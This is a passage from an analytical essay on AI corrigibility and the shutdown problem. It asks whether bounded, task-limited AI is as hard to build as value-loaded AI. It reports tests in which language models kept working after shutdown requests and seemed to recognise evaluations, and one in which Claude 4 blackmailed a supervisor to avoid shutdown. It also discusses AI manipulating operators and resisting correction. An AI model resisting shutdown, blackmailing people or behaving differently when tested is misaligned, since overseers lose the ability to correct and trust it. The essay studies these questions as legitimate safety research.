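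However, a guarantee can refer to human utility without the machine having to know it. Vigilance depends partly on the person, who can compare letting the machine continue with shutting it down without writing their values into a program. They can also be cautious, because the definition lets them request shutdown more often than necessary. Someone who always requested shutdown would count as vigilant, but would get no work out of the machine.

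Comparing outcomes with shutdown takes much less information than a full account of what the person wants. Ten possible outcomes can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, even without ties, but sorting them into those worse than shutdown and the rest takes ten yes-or-no answers. If the outcome is uncertain, the person also needs a rough idea of how good or bad the outcomes are, which may be enough if shutting down loses little and does no harm.

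The answers have to be right when a plan is dangerous. Suppose an overseer stops 999 of every 1,000 dangerous plans, and shutting down has a value of zero. If a dangerous plan does 10,000 units of harm when carried out, each one proposed does 10 units of harm on average. The machine then does harm overall unless the benefit from its safe plans exceeds the harm from the dangerous ones. Carey and Everitt's guarantee requires vigilance with probability one, and they leave open how close existing methods can get to this.

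An AI may also be able to act cautiously with only partial knowledge of human values, and attainable utility preservation has been suggested as a way to encourage small or reversible effects without a precise account of them. The locked door example shows that this method can also discourage a harmless action. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents, which work in environments that nobody can fully observe. For a narrow job, a tested shutdown procedure and a list of permitted changes would probably be more useful than an impact measure.

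Engineers can write the procedure and the list before the machine starts, and other people can check them. They can't do this for manipulation, because whether a warning leaves out something important depends on what the machine knows and the operator doesn't. The operator at the first clinic therefore could not tell that anything was missing.

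## The argument that bounded designs are as hard as value loading

An AI can't avoid manipulating its operator without knowing something about what the operator wants, and every design that escapes the shutdown theorems leaves something important undefined. These findings suggest that a task-limited AI might be no easier to build than one that shares human values. In steps, the argument is:

1. Any bounded agent worth building meets the conditions of the shutdown theorems.
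2. To be safe to switch off, it therefore needs an unusual preference structure.
3. Nobody has a satisfactory formal account of that structure.
4. Supplying one would take as much as loading human values.
5. Limiting the task therefore saves nothing.

These steps combine claims by different people, some of whom reject the conclusion. Yudkowsky has argued forcefully for the second and third steps, but in the discussion on Arbital he defended the task-limited plan and thought that a sovereign AI is probably much harder to build.

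### Whether useful agents meet the conditions

Taken literally, the first step is too strong. If every useful bounded agent met all of the theorems' conditions, none could have preferences that violate those conditions. It would then be impossible, not just as hard as building an agent with human values, to build a useful agent that could tamper but was sure not to. The step makes more sense as a claim about what developers will get by default.

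On that reading, it is plausible for agents that know about their off switch. But the preferences the second step requires are unusual only among the simple agents that theorists study. Most people, and any agent that minds disobeying a request, already violate a condition of the First Theorem.

It is harder to be sure that an agent's aversion is strong enough. Thornley points out that developers can be no more confident that an agent won't manipulate its button than they are that it violates at least one condition. If they are 95% sure that training produced the right aversion, and have no other reason to expect a violation, they can be at most 95% sure that the agent won't manipulate the button.

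The first two steps also apply to an AI with human values, because the theorems' conditions don't include the size of the task. Suppose an agent cares only about human welfare, expects to do more good by staying on, and doesn't mind tampering with its shutdown button. If it meets the other conditions, the First Theorem implies that it will try to prevent the button from being pressed. A sovereign AI avoids the problem only because its makers don't require it to be correctable.

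### The verdicts since 2015

Soares and colleagues left the problem open in 2015. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that the institute had "tried and failed to find a coherent formula" for an agent that would let people shut it down without seeking shutdown. Gunter and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, corrigibility was still an open problem. Holtman had already published a construction by then, so a lack of claimed solutions can't be the only reason for their view.

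The claims became bolder in 2025. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi claimed to have answered the open question and wrote that corrigibility was "no longer a hazy ideal". Thornley published the case for POST the same year, and Hudson's work on transformed goals followed in 2026.

All three designs are weakest on the requirement that whatever the agent builds should also be correctable. Nayebi's and Hudson's designs meet it mainly by assumption, and POST by itself doesn't meet it. The third step of the argument therefore still holds for full corrigibility. It is much less secure for a single agent that builds nothing, for which several formal accounts now exist, each with its own conditions and drawbacks.

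Developers might also manage without a general account. Gunter and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that is known to be safe, perhaps for contingent reasons, and working out how far its setting can change before it stops being safe.

The third step can't support the conclusion by itself, because nobody has a satisfactory formal account of human values either. Nayebi considers it an advantage that the five-objective design doesn't need an "ill-defined human utility oracle". The argument therefore depends on the fourth step, which compares the two problems. Whether that comparison is right depends on what "as much" measures, which could be at least four things: how much designers have to specify, how much error the design tolerates, how well training carries over to new situations, and how much people can check.

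### How much designers have to specify

Human values would take far more to specify than POST. Thornley notes that POST takes one sentence to state, whereas no simple formula gives what people prefer in each situation. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that human values are too complicated for developers to teach to the first advanced AI, let alone write down by hand. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues that developers who give a machine the goal of following instructions don't have to specify human values precisely, and can use the machine's help to keep it aligned as it becomes more capable.

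Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that bounded designs would be easier in this way. In the discussion with Yudkowsky on Arbital, he saw little hope of stating an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call a harm. Making such predictions already requires a good deal of knowledge about human values.

Yudkowsky replied with the example of a machine that makes a burrito. The machine couldn't predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society, and wouldn't need to. It would avoid needless changes, tell its users about any large effects it expected, and let them decide. It would sometimes ask unnecessary questions or avoid something harmless, but Yudkowsky thought this behavior would still be much easier to specify than all of human value.

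Arbital also describes a more extreme design, the "behaviorist genie", which understands the material world very well but may not model human minds in much detail. It would have trouble planning an elaborate manipulation. It would also have trouble giving honest warnings, because it wouldn't know which facts mattered to its operator. Like the agent at the first clinic, it might fail to mention the backup.

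Christiano's objection is stronger for jobs that involve people than for the burrito example. But even an agent that has to warn its operator properly needs to know only what bears on the operator's decision. That includes part of human values, and in some jobs a large part, but none of the cases so far requires all of them. If the fourth step is a claim about how much information the agent needs, it is probably false.

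### How much error the designs tolerate

A short specification is little help if the smallest mistake in it is fatal. Christiano argues that corrigibility tolerates small mistakes because it has a broad "basin of attraction". An agent that tries to serve its overseer's preferences may misunderstand them slightly, but it also knows that the overseer would want the misunderstanding corrected. It therefore helps to correct the misunderstanding, and prefers to build successors that understand the preferences more accurately. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

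Suppose the agent is wrong about 20 of its overseer's preferences, and each round of correction removes half of the remaining errors. After five rounds, fewer than one error remains on average. An agent that pursued its distorted version of human values would have a reason to resist the first round, and might keep all 20 errors.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, builds a design on this idea. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI whose only goal is to empower a particular person to guide and correct it. Harms argues that this goal is unusual because an agent that has it doesn't try to protect the goal from change, so an almost-corrigible AI should help people make it more corrigible. The idea has had very little testing. Wilbin, who interviewed Harms, reports that Harms knows of essentially no benchmarks, training runs or experimental papers based on the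 theory.

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen objects that this process removes only the errors that people can detect. He compares the process to designing a new kind of cargo ship when the only place to test it is a lake. The builders can fix every leak they find, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They need a theory of how storms and wear differ from conditions on the lake, and no such theory exists for AI. If four of the agent's 20 errors appear only after it has helped run several large research projects and redesigned parts of itself, the rounds of correction will remove only the other 16.

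The agent's own help may not be enough, because it too would be guessing how it will behave in conditions it has never met. Developers could also make the problem worse by training the agent to avoid each failure they notice. The bad behaviour would disappear from the tests, but its cause might remain, and the developers would have lost the evidence of it.

Gillen sees a further problem with Harms's design. The human and the AI work together on the AI's next version, and the AI refrains from making its own changes only because the human doesn't want them. The AI might therefore benefit from letting the human make certain mistakes, or from encouraging them. Harms relies on a strict preference against manipulation to prevent this, so the design needs a good definition of manipulation. That definition is the part of a bounded design most likely to need information about values.

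Given these objections, the basin is narrower than Christiano and Harms hope, but value loading still leaves less room for error. The makers of a sovereign AI can't detect its hidden errors either, and they don't plan to correct the visible ones once it is running. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* raises the possibility that human values have their own basin, which could exist if an AI with roughly the right values also wanted to find out where it was wrong. But the AI would have to care more about what people actually value than about its current version of those values, which is close to the attitude that makes Christiano's agent correctable.

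### Whether training carries over

The fourth step is strongest when "hard" means hard to instil in a way that lasts. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that corrigibility is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", where consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions for their results. He compares instilling it to taking a system that has learned arithmetic from many examples and training it to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The training may work on the problems it covers, but 555 conflicts with everything else the system has learned, so the system will probably revert to 444 in unfamiliar problems. Similarly, an agent that has learned to overcome obstacles in general would have to make an exception for its off switch.

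Human values don't conflict with goal pursuit in this way, because an agent that has them can use all of its planning ability to promote them. By this measure, corrigibility could be harder to instil than human values.

Harms's design is partly an answer to this. An agent whose main goal is to cure cancer has to make an exception to that goal to let people switch it off. An agent whose only goal is to keep a person able to correct it needs no such exception, and better planning should make it more corrigible. I think this is a good reply to the arithmetic analogy, but it assumes that training can produce exactly that goal.

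Yudkowsky doubts that training can reliably produce any particular goal. An agent with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, so experience tends to correct it. An agent whose goal matches the intended one in training, but not elsewhere, can succeed at everything it tries without ever learning that its goal is wrong. This is as much a problem for human values as for corrigibility, and human values are more complicated. When Yudkowsky compares the two approaches directly, the corrigible one comes out as unworkable, but "less so than CEV". (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's idea of a sovereign AI that does what humanity would want if it had thought things through.)

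### What people can check

People can see whether a machine stopped when they told it to, but they can't easily judge whether a plan for the next century is good. Yudkowsky warns that their approval is a poor guide, since an AI can win it by deceiving them.

When Biyani and colleagues ran shutdown tests on language models without a way to verify requests, 77% of the non-compliant responses neither refused nor asked for a delay. The models just carried on with the task, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed most of the failures.

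A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their average estimate was about 95% or higher for the two sets of coding tasks and 79% for recordings of real developers' work. The average for transcripts from ordinary use was 81%, so the recordings looked about as natural as real use.

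Tests of whether a model tries to prevent a shutdown are rarer and harder to interpret. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues also found resistance to shutdown in a maths test, but it vanished when researchers at Google DeepMind told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more, so the original resistance probably had more to do with unclear instructions than with self-preservation.

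The 2025 and 2026 tests can show how often particular models obey or interfere in particular settings, and so whether current training tends to produce stoppable systems. They can't confirm or refute the theorems, because the theorems apply only to agents whose preferences meet certain conditions, and the tests don't establish whether a model's preferences meet them. A model might comply because its preferences violate a condition or because it had no chance to tamper, and it might resist because it misunderstood the request.

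### Whether value loading would solve the shutdown problem

Thornley observes that an AI that always did what people wanted would also shut down whenever they wanted it to. If that is right, solving value loading would also solve the shutdown problem, so the shutdown problem couldn't be the harder of the two.

This is true of an AI that does what people want at the time. It isn't true of the sovereign AI that Yudkowsky describes, which pursues what people would want after ideal reflection and doesn't let them stop it. If its operators panicked and ordered it to shut down during a project they would have approved on reflection, it would continue. It also isn't true of an AI that permanently pursues the particular things people want today, even after their wants change. Thornley gives this case as another reason to have a shutdown button, since people could then switch off the AI and build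 another.

The reasoning can also fail if the values are slightly wrong. Imagine an AI that chooses among 1,000 plans. It scores 999 of them as people would, and the best of those is worth 10. It scores the last plan at 50, although that plan is really worth −50. The AI picks this plan because it has the highest score. When people order it to stop, it scores stopping at 0 and continuing at 50, so it has a reason to resist.

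Now suppose its values also include respect for orders, so that it loses 100 points for disobeying one. It then stops, and people can correct the score of the bad plan. But if its makers also got this value slightly wrong, so that it loses only 40 points, it carries on. Even with the full 100, it would have a reason to keep people from giving the order. So approximately correct values solve the shutdown problem only if those about obedience and manipulation are accurate enough. Those are roughly the values that a task-limited design tries to get right first.

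Thornley argues that shutdown is worth working on separately because full alignment may fail. The separate work helps less if alignment and shutdown are likely to fail together. If each has a 20% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail 4% of the time. If the same fault in training causes both failures, both fail 20% of the time, and the off switch adds no protection.

Value loading also has formal obstacles. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* cites an earlier analysis by Nayebi, also from 2025, of how hard it is to align an AI with many objectives. Nayebi found inherent complexity barriers when there are too many objectives, even for rational agents with unlimited computing power, and even if the alignment only has to be approximate and probable. Nayebi concludes that designers should settle on a small set of values.

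This favours bounded designs, which need fewer objectives, though the count can be misleading. Nayebi's design has five, and one of them is low impact. If making that objective work meant listing every change that people would mind, it would contain many other objectives. The result rules out the assumption that only bounded designs face impossibility results, but it doesn't show that human values are too numerous to load into an AI.

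### From the fourth step to the fifth

Even if making an AI correctable took as much work as giving it human values, limiting its task could still reduce the work elsewhere, since the AI could be less powerful and its users could supply the long-term judgement. To find out where, Yudkowsky suggests that researchers think about sovereign AI first, list every problem it raises, and then check whether a task-limited design makes each one easier. Researchers who start with a task-limited design may miss some of those problems.

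Christiano comes closest to accepting the conclusion, but for an optimistic reason. He proposes taking a safe machine that regularly consults its users and changing it so that it usually predicts their answers and only occasionally asks. If its predictions are good, it should be about as safe as the original while needing much less supervision. Building a safe task-limited AI would then be most of the work of building a safe autonomous one. He also expects errors in these predictions to be mostly harmless, since a machine doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its users won't order their own deaths.

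Yudkowsky accepts much of this but thinks the predictions would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in each round of questions. In any one round, the best guess is that the user won't object. Over 100 independent rounds, a real user would object at least once about 63% of the time, but a machine that always acted on its best guess would never hear the objection. Yudkowsky also doubts that the machines people should build first could reliably predict their users at the most critical moments.

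If Christiano is right about prediction, the two designs are close in difficulty because autonomy is easier to reach than it looks. They are also close if, as Yudkowsky thought possible, nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do what its makers specify at all. Either view would make the fifth step roughly true, but neither depends on the shutdown theorems. Even with a proof that some agent could safely leave its off switch alone, developers would still have to work out how to train a real system to become that agent.
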